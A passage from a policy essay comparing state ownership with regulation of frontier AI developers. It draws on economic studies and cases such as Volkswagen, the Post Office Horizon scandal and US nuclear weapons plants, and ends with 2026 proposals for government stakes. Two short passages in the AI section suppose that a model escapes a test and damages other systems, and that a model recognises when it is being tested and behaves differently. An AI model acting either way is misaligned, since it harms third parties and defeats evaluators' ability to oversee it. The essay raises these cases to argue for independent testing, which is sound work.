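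But officials also have to be willing to act. In the mid-1990s a company called ESMOR ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service. It hired former warehouse guards, which the contract allowed, but gave staff less training than the contract required and told them not to share information with the immigration officers working there. The service could have proved some of these failings but did too little about them. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

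### Owners who don't know enough to decide

An owner can have the legal right to make a decision and still leave it to somebody else. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the boss finds out, the boss chooses. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, because picking a different project without that knowledge could turn out worse.

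Suppose ministers own a developer and have formal authority over all its decisions, but understand only a fifth of them, while its managers understand nine-tenths. If the chance that the managers understand a decision doesn't depend on whether the ministers do, the ministers' preference prevails in 20% of cases and the managers' in 72%. In the other 8%, neither group knows enough to recommend anything.

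Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors share control. All three conditions would probably apply to a state-owned AI company. If its managers gave ministers a day's notice that they wanted to release a model, several departments would have only that day to understand the test results and agree on an objection.

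Closer supervision would help, but in the model, subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when they expect their boss to overrule them. A government that questioned every experiment might prevent some bad ones but also discourage researchers from proposing new safeguards.

Ownership can even reduce candour. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a subordinate whose goals differ greatly from the boss's tells the boss less than an independent agent would, because a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule the subordinate. Managers eager to release a model might therefore hide their doubts from a state owner. But the independent agent in their analysis has nothing to fear from speaking, whereas a regulated company could face a fine or a blocked release. Their result is a good reason not to assume that ownership brings candour, but it doesn't show that regulation brings more.

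After France nationalised several large companies in the 1980s, its finance ministry claimed to know less about them than when they were private, according to Laffont. As private companies, they had given the ministry information to justify their subsidies. Under state ownership, their directors had political connections and could go straight to the president. The ministry may have exaggerated because it had lost influence, but its account fits the theory well.

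Laffont adds that a government loses the information in a company's share price if it takes the company off the stock market. This loss is small for AI safety, because investors watch a developer's revenue closely but know little more than anyone else about whether its tests were thorough.

### Managers with two masters

The managers of a regulated private company answer to both shareholders and the regulator, whose aims differ. *Privatization and incentives* (Laffont and Tirole, 1990) treats this conflict as the main drawback of private ownership. Each side sets rewards and penalties to suit itself, and these partly cancel out. If shareholders offer the chief executive a bonus for releasing a model by March and the regulator threatens a penalty for unfinished tests, the chief executive has only a weak incentive to do what either wants.

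State ownership removes the shareholders, but it gives managers less reason to build things, because the government can take what they have built and use it for other purposes. A team that spent two years improving a model for hospitals might see ministers move its computing to a defence project. Laffont and Tirole's theory doesn't favour one form of ownership in general, and it optimistically treats the state as a single owner. A defence ministry, a finance ministry and a safety agency could easily give the same company conflicting instructions, and its managers could then follow whichever suited them.

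### The expectation of rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that socialist governments never closed state companies that lost money, and he called this a soft budget constraint. According to a summary by Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), managers who knew that the state would cover their losses barely responded to prices and kept demanding more materials, which led to shortages throughout the economy.

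Even a sensible government can end up funding a bad project to completion. Suppose a state-owned developer has spent $10 billion on a model and needs another $3 billion to finish it, and the finished model will be worth $5 billion. The project was a mistake, but the $10 billion is already spent, so paying the last $3 billion gains the government $2 billion. Managers who expect the government to keep paying have little reason to avoid bad projects.

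*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* uses the same idea to improve on the model by Hart and colleagues, who assume without explanation that government managers are easier to replace than private ones. In the revised model, public managers have weak incentives because they lack control rights and have softer budgets. This seems more realistic for AI, where managers would be hard to replace.

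Private companies can expect rescue too. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) notes that economists apply the concept of soft budget constraints to market economies as well as socialist ones. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all depended on one developer's models, a government would hesitate to let that developer fail, whoever owned it. State ownership makes a rescue more likely because ministers would be saving their own investment and would be blamed if the company collapsed.

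A soft budget has one advantage for AI safety, since a developer that is sure of its funding doesn't have to release a model early to pay next month's computing bill. But the developer also has less to fear from an expensive accident. A fine imposed by its own government would only move money from one public account to another, so a regulator would need penalties that affect the managers personally, such as dismissal.

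## Do state-owned organisations behave better than regulated private ones?

State-owned organisations don't behave better in general, and in some industries they behave slightly worse. Government-owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in America break environmental law a little more often than privately owned ones. But listed companies with a large state shareholder tend to get better environmental ratings. Patients in American nursing homes also became more likely to die after private equity firms bought the homes. Researchers either compared owners who face the same rules or followed organisations through a change of owner.

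### Public and private utilities under the same law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares public and private facilities that do much the same work. It uses US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals between 2000 and 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities between 2010 and 2013. It adjusts for differences such as size, state, local incomes and earlier violations.

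| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution law in a given year | 9% more likely |
| Failing to meet core duties under air law, often persistently | 20% more likely |
| Unsafe drinking water or missing treatment | 14% more violations |
| Failure to test water or report the results properly | 29% more violations |
| Fine after a breach of air law | 20% less likely |
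| Formal enforcement after a breach of water law | 3% less likely, possibly by chance |

The result on testing and reporting is the most revealing, because missed samples are entirely the fault of a utility's managers, whereas even a well-run utility may have to draw its water from a polluted river.

These percentages make the gap look bigger than it is. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking air pollution law in a typical year, and public ownership added about one percentage point to the chance of a violation. Having broken the law the year before added 52 points, so an inspector would learn far more from a facility's record than from who owns it.

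The gap in air violations also could no longer be distinguished from chance when the researchers included every kind of facility. Public utilities may serve places that private companies didn't want, and data on local incomes only partly capture that difference.

Konisky and Teodoro suggest two reasons for the gap. Public managers often need politicians' approval to raise prices or buy equipment, which makes compliance harder for them. Punishment is also less of a threat to them, because a fine falls on the same public that the regulator is protecting, and the EPA couldn't realistically shut down a public body like the US Navy. The study can't show which reason matters more. Lenient punishment is probably not the whole explanation, though, because public water utilities clearly committed more violations than private ones, while enforcement differed little between the two.

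In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. He suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company that the US government has owned since 1933, avoided regulation in a way that private companies seldom can. In the 1970s it was building the Tellico Dam, which threatened a protected fish called the snail darter. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the law protecting the fish barred the TVA from finishing the dam. Congress exempted the dam from that law the following year, and the TVA completed it. Konisky and Teodoro cite research showing that the TVA also resisted the Clean Air Act and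 the Clean Water Act.

A later dispute allows a comparison with private companies. In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven private power companies for modifying old coal plants without adding the required pollution controls. The EPA accused the TVA of the same thing but sent it an administrative order instead of suing, because the TVA is part of the federal government. A federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the order had no legal force. The TVA settled in 2011, agreeing to close 18 coal-fired units, spend an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion on controls, and pay a $10 million penalty.

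Private companies could also delay for years. American Electric Power, one of the seven, settled in 2007, and Alabama Power, part of another of the seven, fought until 2015. The TVA had an advantage over them because the government usually enforced the rules by suing, and suing the TVA was awkward.

### Pollution prices and environmental ratings

Fines and taxes work on companies that care about money, but a state-controlled company may care more about what ministers want. Italy's electricity market offers a good test because every generator has to buy permits for its carbon emissions under the same EU scheme. *Inefficiency of carbon pricing with government-owned companies*, a VoxEU article by the economists Baranek, Boffa and Kastl, summarises their study of hourly bids from January 2006 to August 2018. When permits added €1 to the cost of producing electricity, most generators raised their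 prices by about 93 cents. Enel, which the Italian state controls with less than a third of the shares, raised its prices by about 29 cents.

A company with more market power might set prices differently whoever owned it, so the researchers built a model of bidding to separate the effect of ownership from that of market power. They estimated that Enel took account of only about 15% of the extra cost of its emissions, compared with about 75% for the others. Its investment in renewable energy also followed the permit price less closely. They think Enel was keeping electricity prices steady to please voters. The main weakness is that Enel was both the only state-controlled company in the comparison and the largest generator, so the result depends on how well the model separates ownership from size.

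Yet state ownership can improve a company's conduct in ways the government wants. *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021) studied listed companies in 44 countries between 2004 and 2017, counting a company as state-owned if governments held at least 25% of its votes or freely traded shares. The state-owned companies had better environmental ratings than others and emitted less carbon dioxide relative to their assets. They also did better on social issues, but neither better nor worse on corporate governance.

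Several findings make it more plausible that ownership caused the difference. State-owned companies, especially utilities, improved their environmental ratings after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, and also when their country's government moved to the left. The effect was stronger in countries with weak environmental regulation, where a government has more reason to act through its own companies. The researchers found no such effect when the shareholder was a foreign government or a sovereign wealth fund, which invests public money mainly for financial return. State ownership seems to change a company's conduct when the government holding the shares wants that change, so its effect could differ after an election.

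The ratings are a weakness because they draw heavily on companies' own reports and websites, and a state-owned company might just be better at describing its good works. The emissions figures are harder to embellish, but they cover only one kind of damage. The study also leaves out unlisted state companies, and Hsu and colleagues did not test whether ownership works better than regulation.

Their results are compatible with Enel's behaviour. A government can encourage a state-owned company to build wind farms and also expect it to keep electricity cheap. The company then responds more to the government's wishes than to the price of a permit, so a regulator's financial penalties will probably affect it less than they would a private company.

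Broader comparisons are harder to interpret. Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions* reports that more state-owned companies increased their emissions in 2024 than reduced them, while most investor-owned companies reduced theirs. But many of the state-owned companies are in Asia, where demand for energy is growing quickly. A comparison of 76 countries published by the LSE found that state ownership of large companies doesn't always go with higher emissions, and that countries with carbon trading were the exception.

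Liang and Langbein (2021) found lower sulphur dioxide emissions in Chinese provinces where state companies were more dominant, but only if the province had few corruption investigations. This might mean that state ownership reduces emissions when officials are honest, though few investigations could also mean that corruption was going uninvestigated.

### Water and nuclear power after a change of owner

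Studying the same organisation before and after its owner changes removes many of the differences that complicate these comparisons. Between 1991 and 1999, about 30% of Argentina's municipalities, home to about 60% of its population, transferred their water services to private companies. In *Water for Life* (2005), Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Ernesto Schargrodsky compared child deaths there with those in the remaining municipalities. Child mortality fell by 8% where private companies took over, and by 26% in the poorest areas. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell, while deaths from causes unrelated to water did not, so a general improvement in health care probably doesn't explain the result.

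The municipalities weren't chosen at random, though child mortality had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand. It is also hard to separate the effect of the new owners from the effect of the money they invested in neglected pipes. The private operator in Buenos Aires had a contract that required it to connect nearly every household, and a new agency supervised it. A government that had given its own water company the same money and targets might have saved many of the same children. The national government took back the Buenos Aires service in 2006 after a long dispute over prices and investment.

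American nuclear power provides a test of the effect of stronger profit incentives. When several states deregulated electricity, about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities that charged prices set by officials to companies that sold power at market prices. Most of the previous owners were also private, so the case does not compare public with private ownership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still regulated all the reactors, but some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

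*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions and fires, exposed their workers to less radiation, and produced more electricity. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, and researchers can't measure the chance of a catastrophic accident directly.

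The improvement may also be an artefact of the data. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence that the sales improved safety is therefore weak, and there is no good evidence that they damaged it.

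In an article for the LSE's blog on American politics, Hausman (2014) explains why profit and safety might have gone together. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. Under the old system, a utility could pass many of its costs on to customers, so it had less to lose from a stoppage. But this explanation relies on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Hausman also warns that an owner might skip repairs at a plant that is about to shut for good, because there would be no future profits to protect.

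### Private equity and nursing homes

Stronger profit incentives had a much worse effect in nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit homes in the United States between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms, which buy companies and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years, acquired 1,674 of these homes. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients, who were often recovering after time in hospital.

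A simple comparison showed that deaths during the stay and the following 90 days rose by about 2% after a buyout. This understated the effect because the homes began to take healthier patients. A second estimate therefore used how close patients lived to a home owned by private equity. People tend to choose a home nearby, and the distance has little to do with how ill they are. By this estimate, going to a home owned by private equity increased mortality by 11%, or roughly two extra deaths for every 100 patients.

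The homes also cut nursing assistants' hours per patient by 3%, while interest payments more than tripled. Patients lost more of their mobility and reported more pain. But the homes employed more registered nurses and seem to have maintained care for the most seriously ill, so the harm fell mainly on lower-risk patients.

Private equity firms didn't choose their targets at random, so the same effect might not appear in the homes they passed over. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio, which Gupta and colleagues also note, found little decline in quality, though that study did not examine deaths. Most importantly, Gupta and colleagues compared private owners with one another, so their results are strong evidence that the kind of private owner matters, but they don't show that a state-run home would be safer.

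Research on hospitals comes closer to that question. *The effect of health-care privatisation on the quality of care* (2024), by Benjamin Goodair and Aaron Reeves, reviewed 13 studies that followed health services over time. Hospitals that moved from public to private ownership tended to become more profitable, mainly by employing fewer staff and being more selective about patients. Increases in privatisation often went with worse health outcomes. Thirteen studies from several health systems are a small basis for a general rule, but their findings point in the opposite direction from those of the Argentine water study.

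### Volkswagen's part-owner

Four cases, including the TVA's, show how individual organisations within these averages can behave. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes at Volkswagen, enough to block major decisions. Its premier and another minister sit on the supervisory board, which appoints the company's top managers. From about 2008, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

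Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's deception. Researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust fumes on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Regulators in California and at the EPA then spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain the results. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. The rule requiring approval before sale gave them leverage that a fine alone might not have.

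There is no public evidence that Lower Saxony's ministers knew about the software. A seat on the supervisory board gave them a vote on Volkswagen's strategy, but board members don't normally review engine software. The state also depended on the company for jobs. In October 2015 the premier, Stephan Weil, sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech on the scandal before delivering it to the state parliament. He said he did this to avoid legal mistakes.

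In 2018 German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion, and the money went to Lower Saxony. The state owned about 12% of the company's shares, so it indirectly bore roughly €120 million of the fine. American authorities, which held no stake in the company, had already imposed $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The Porsche and Piëch families held most of the votes, so the case is better evidence about minority state stakes than about full state ownership.

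### The Post Office and Horizon

The British government owned all of the Post Office and still failed to stop one of the country's worst miscarriages of justice. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, of offences such as theft and false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, a computer system whose faults could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office brought about 700 of the cases itself, which it could do because anyone in England and Wales can start a private prosecution. In those cases it was the investigator, the alleged victim and the prosecutor.

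Ministers treated the complaints as a matter for the company's managers. In 2010 the responsible minister, Ed Davey, at first refused to meet Alan Bates, who led the sub-postmasters' campaign, saying that the government kept the company at arm's length. A civil servant joined the board in 2012, but the Post Office continued to defend Horizon. Its managers had real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because the government relied on them to say whether the system worked.

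Journalists, campaigners and 555 sub-postmasters who sued the Post Office brought out the truth. In the sub-postmasters' case, the High Court ruled in 2019 that Horizon contained serious faults. Parliament cancelled most of the convictions in 2024. The following year, a public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. The government has paid more than £1 billion in compensation because the Post Office could not afford it.

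A private company could have done much of this too. Fujitsu, the private supplier of Horizon, knew about some of the faults, and its employees gave evidence for the prosecution. But the case shows that owning every share does not guarantee that a government will learn about serious misconduct, or want to hear about it.

### Nuclear weapons plants that regulated themselves

The American nuclear weapons complex is the closest of these cases to a secret, state-owned AI project. The government owned the plants, set their safety rules and judged whether they complied. The Atomic Energy Commission had these roles first, and the Department of Energy took them over in 1977. Private contractors ran the plants, but the government covered most of the contractors' costs and legal liability. The officials who could have slowed production to protect workers and neighbours were also under pressure to produce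 weapons, and secrecy kept most outsiders from checking on the plants.

At Hanford in Washington State, plutonium production left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks. More than a third of the tanks are known or suspected to have leaked. The US Department of Energy now estimates that cleaning up all its sites will cost more than $500 billion.

Outside regulators were slow to gain control over the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the department's Y-12 plant in Tennessee had to obey hazardous waste law. In June 1989 the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals. When Ohio tried to fine the department for pollution at another plant,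 the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the federal government was immune from such fines. Later that year Congress changed the hazardous waste law so that states could fine federal sites.

Civilian reactors had an independent regulator from 1975 and never produced contamination on the scale of the weapons plants. The comparison is imperfect because the weapons plants did dirtier work, much of it in the hurried early years of the Cold War. Even so, an owner that had to answer to an outside inspector would have found it harder to leave waste in leaking tanks for decades.

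### Why the results differ

| Case | What managers had reason to do | Could outsiders see poor conduct? | Who could make them change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors after sale | Keep the reactor running | Partly, through inspectors on site | A regulator that could close the plant |
| Nursing homes after buyouts | Spend less on basic care | Patients and families often couldn't | Regulators, with limited effect |
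| Argentine water companies | Connect more customers | Yes, from connections and water tests | The authorities that awarded the contracts |
| Volkswagen | Sell diesel cars that passed the test | Only by testing cars on the road | Regulators that could refuse approval |
| Post Office | Defend Horizon and recover money | Only with access to the system's records | The government as owner, and the courts |
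| Nuclear weapons plants | Produce weapons | Rarely, because of secrecy | Almost nobody outside the department before the 1980s |

A strong profit incentive is dangerous when most of the harm falls on somebody else, so the strength of the incentive alone doesn't predict conduct very well. Reactor owners and private equity firms both had strong reasons to make money, but a reactor stopped earning when it malfunctioned, while a nursing home owned by a private equity firm could lose some of its staff and still receive its fees. About three-quarters of a typical home's revenue came from the government.

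The evidence on whether competition reduces that danger is mixed. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which private equity ownership increased the availability of nurses in competitive markets and reduced it where a few homes dominated. But they also cite studies showing that patients barely respond to published quality ratings.

An independent regulator matters under both kinds of ownership. The Post Office and the weapons plants were fully state-owned and went badly wrong while nobody outside could overrule them. Volkswagen had plenty of regulators, but the German ones didn't uncover the fraud, and German officials had more jobs and votes at stake in the company than American officials did.

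The most consistent disadvantage of public ownership in this evidence is that governments are reluctant to punish their own organisations. Public bodies were less likely to be fined under air law, the TVA faced an order instead of a lawsuit, and the federal government was immune from Ohio's fines. A government can reduce the problem by giving regulators explicit power over public bodies, but it has to do so against the wishes of its own departments.

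### From utilities and care homes to AI developers

None of the percentages in these studies should be used to forecast how AI companies would behave. Konisky and Teodoro studied thousands of power plants, hospitals and water utilities, which used fairly stable technology under laws that had existed for decades. If a government bought one of the few frontier developers, the company's record over the next few years would be a single case, and nobody could say how much of it was due to the new owner.

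A government would also probably not buy a typical developer. It might take over one that was close to bankruptcy, had just caused an accident, or was especially important to the armed forces. Any of these would affect the company's later conduct, making it hard to tell how much of that conduct was due to state ownership. Studies of private equity buyouts of nursing homes have the same problem, because the firms choose which homes to buy.

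For AI, the mechanisms behind these findings are more useful than the averages. A frontier developer is more like a nursing home than a nuclear reactor because its other products can keep earning money after a model escapes from a test and damages another company's systems. A credible stop order would put a private developer closer to the position of a reactor owner, who loses income when the reactor is shut down. It would have less effect on a state-owned developer if ministers covered the lost income.

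Poor conduct is also hard to detect in AI. Volkswagen's software cheated emissions tests by recognising the conditions under which inspectors tested cars. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty when a model can tell that it is being tested, though the developer may not have intended the deception or even know about it. A government with a seat on the board would still have this problem, which independent tests under realistic conditions might solve whoever owned the company.

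Misconduct has lasted for years under both regulation and state ownership. Volkswagen's fraud lasted about seven years, and the state-owned Post Office defended Horizon for nearly two decades. At that pace, a regulator or an owner would discover a problem with an AI model long after the developer had replaced it.

Problems are also harder to detect when there are few companies to compare. Konisky and Teodoro detected the weaknesses of public utilities by comparing them with private ones. If a government merged the frontier developers into one national project, inspectors would lose competitors' test results and incident rates, which might have shown that something was wrong. Secrecy would make this worse by excluding outside researchers and journalists, like those who exposed problems at Volkswagen and the Post Office.

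A state that wants to own a frontier developer therefore has good reason to set up an independent regulator first, with the power to stop the state's own models. Adding one is much harder once a department depends on what the company produces. In 1995 an advisory committee recommended that outsiders regulate nuclear safety at the Department of Energy's sites, but the department still regulates most of it itself.

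## What would a government stake in AI companies change?

A government stake changes how an AI developer behaves only if it comes with votes, a veto or some other power over its decisions. Shares without such power bring the government only money, which is the main goal of many supporters in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a stake that would bring both money and votes. The smaller stakes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and President Trump have discussed would mostly serve to share AI profits with the public, and nobody has published their voting terms.

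### Half of every company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares, leaving the government with half of each company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Shares issued later, including those paid to staff, would trigger the tax again.

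The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics, so it would reach well beyond the frontier developers. Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from the covered ones, so Alphabet could no longer own Google DeepMind and SpaceX could no longer own xAI.

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would give voting rights to a seven-member commission. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) had reported, before the bill's text appeared, that ordinary Americans would get them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the American people. The commission would also fill as many board seats as its shares allowed.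 Its directors would have to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency, even at other shareholders' expense, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

With half of the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but would need some support from other shareholders to pass one. A company that underpaid the tax would owe 60%, which would give the government control. The bill also requires new shares in every class. Read literally, this would give the government a copy of the special share that the OpenAI Foundation uses to appoint OpenAI's directors. The bill has no rule for disagreements between the two holders, and a deadlock would probably leave the existing managers in charge.

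Another clause of the bill, which matters more for safety, forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct. A shareholder that owned half of every leading developer could ask them all to finish their tests before releasing a model, so that none had to fear being overtaken, but a court might well apply the ban to such a joint delay. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the government's directors would have the same goals at every company. If the ban did work, it would remove one of the best safety arguments for owning half of the whole industry.

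### Altman's 5% and Trump's partnership

Altman asked to meet Sanders in June and told him that he supported public ownership of shares in AI companies, but not as much as 50% (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. No other developer had indicated that it would take part.

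President Trump spoke in June of a "partnership" in which "pieces could be given to the American public", as quoted by Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. The talks were about companies handing over shares voluntarily. The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* lists options that policymakers and others had suggested, including government representatives on boards, special taxes, and federal funding in exchange for shares. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that Trump's administration already held stakes in about 20 other private companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

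| Proposal | What the state would get | Legal route | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | 50% of every share class, with votes and board seats | Act of Congress, with a likely court challenge | Introduced in June; no vote |
| Altman | 5% of each leading developer; votes unspecified | Companies' consent, and probably an act of Congress | Early talks reported in July; no deal publicly known |
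| Trump | Voluntary stakes of unspecified size | Companies' consent, and a law that lets an agency take shares | No published terms; no deal publicly known |
| Full nationalisation | The whole company | Act of Congress and compensation for the owners | No official plan |

Sanders plans to reintroduce his superintelligence ban in January, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). The wealth fund bill will also expire with the current Congress, so he would have to reintroduce it too, and it would face the same risk of a veto.

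### How the government could get the shares

Consent solves most of the government's legal problems, because a company that agrees to hand over shares is unlikely to sue. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) explains that few statutes expressly let agencies take shares, but several are broad enough not to rule it out. The Commerce Department used a law on semiconductor grants to take its stake in Intel. The Pentagon appears to have used the Defense Production Act, which covers purchases of critical technology, to take a 15% stake in the mining company MP Materials. The government obtained its golden share in US Steel as a condition of approving a Japanese takeover. If a foreign investor wanted a large part of an AI developer, officials could try to impose a similar condition.

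Each of these routes has limits. An agency can't spend money that Congress hasn't provided, and a 1945 law restricts agencies from acquiring companies to do government work. Harrell thinks a company will eventually sue if officials regularly demand shares in return for permits. Paying the proceeds to households is harder still. Cato's Tad DeHaven points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that a president can't create a sovereign wealth fund by executive order.

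The Sanders bill would take shares without consent. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that this violates the Fifth Amendment's compensation rule, because taking half a company is no different from taking half a house. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, which would not require compensation. But a tax that only a few dozen companies pay, in voting stock, looks a lot like a seizure, so the companies or their shareholders would have a strong case against it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says only that they may bring a challenge.

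### The Intel stake and the US Steel golden share

In August 2025 the US government bought 433 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a stake of 9.9%. It paid the $8.9 billion with money that Intel was already due to receive for building chip factories. Intel described the stake as passive. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business.

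The government lost some control in the Intel deal. Harrell reports that the Commerce Department released Intel from its grant obligations as far as the law allowed, and paid the money early. Before the deal, officials could have demanded money back if Intel failed to build the factories. Afterwards, they held shares that they had promised to vote as Intel's directors wished. They may also have obtained private promises, but none are public.

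The US Steel golden share has almost the opposite terms. The government paid nothing for it and receives no dividends. Under the company's 2025 charter, US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, cut promised investments, send jobs or production abroad, or close certain plants early. After Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments take over that power. The government can also appoint a director.

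In September 2025 US Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called the chief executive to say that Trump would use the government's golden share to prevent it. The company reversed its decision within days. One case can't show how often a veto works, but this single share gave the government more power than its 433 million Intel shares could have in such a dispute, because US Steel's charter covered the decision.

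| Holding | Delay a release | Replace the chief executive | Cut a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% without votes | No | No | No |
| Passive 10%, on Intel's terms | No | No; it normally votes with the board | No |
| 50% with votes | Yes, if its directors can win a board vote | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, through the budget, on the same condition |
| Golden share | Only if the charter lists releases | Only if the charter lists the appointment | Only if the charter lists large training runs |

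An exact copy of the US Steel share would be useless for delaying a model. It could make a training run harder to cut, because US Steel's charter protects planned investment. A golden share designed for AI safety would have to cover releases, large training runs and perhaps the use of a new model for further AI research. Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, argues that the government needs a golden share in the leading developers because control is the main reason to have a stake. Such a share would work much like a licensing law. The government could obtain it by agreement, without waiting for Congress, but an agreement might lack the published standards and court review that a good licensing law would have.

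Small ordinary holdings have little effect even when they carry votes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owned about 1% of Tesla in November 2025 and voted against a pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion. More than 75% of the votes cast were in favour.

A government can also have power over a company before it owns any of it. In March 2009 the Obama administration made General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign. The government was then a lender to the company and didn't become its majority shareholder until July. It could force Wagoner out because General Motors would have run out of money without more federal loans. A government would find it much harder to pressure a frontier AI developer with plenty of private investors.

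### When the state profits from a company it polices

A government that owns part of a developer loses money when it restrains that developer. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a stake would give officials a "vested interest" when deciding whether to limit a release. The talks about a 5% government stake in OpenAI became public less than a week after the company delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

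A larger stake would give the government more reason to avoid rules that lower the companies' value. If blocking a release reduced OpenAI's value by 2%, a 5% stake would lose the US government about $850 million on paper, roughly what it spends in an hour. Few officials would approve a dangerous model to avoid that loss. Under the Sanders bill, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 a person. If strict rules lowered the value of all the companies by a fifth, each person's annual payment would eventually fall by about $200.

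Annual payments from a government stake in AI companies could create a lobby of millions of households that want the companies to grow. Alaska's oil dividend shows that voters notice such payments. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016 to help close a budget gap, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship two years later after promising to restore it.

The best evidence for the conflict comes from telephone companies. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman, in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006), studied 15 EU countries between 1997 and 2003. New telephone companies had to pay the former monopoly to connect calls to its customers, and a national regulator set or approved the price. The price was higher where the state owned more of the former monopoly, so regulators seem to have favoured companies in which their governments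 had invested. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government. The study covers only prices, though, and a safety regulator might better resist pressure to favour a state-owned company, because a disaster would embarrass the government too.

General Motors is fairly weak evidence that government ownership makes regulators more lenient. In 2010, when the government was the company's largest shareholder, US safety officials declined to investigate airbags that had failed to open in some of its cars. General Motors began recalling the cars for a faulty ignition switch in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares. But the officials had also declined to investigate in 2007, before the government owned any shares, and government reviewers later blamed poor analysis of the data.

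Senator Elizabeth Warren worries that even a partial stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would encourage a bailout, Quartz reports. The Sanders bill bars the fund from helping a failing company, but Congress could still use other money to do so.

### Can an arm's-length fund separate the roles?

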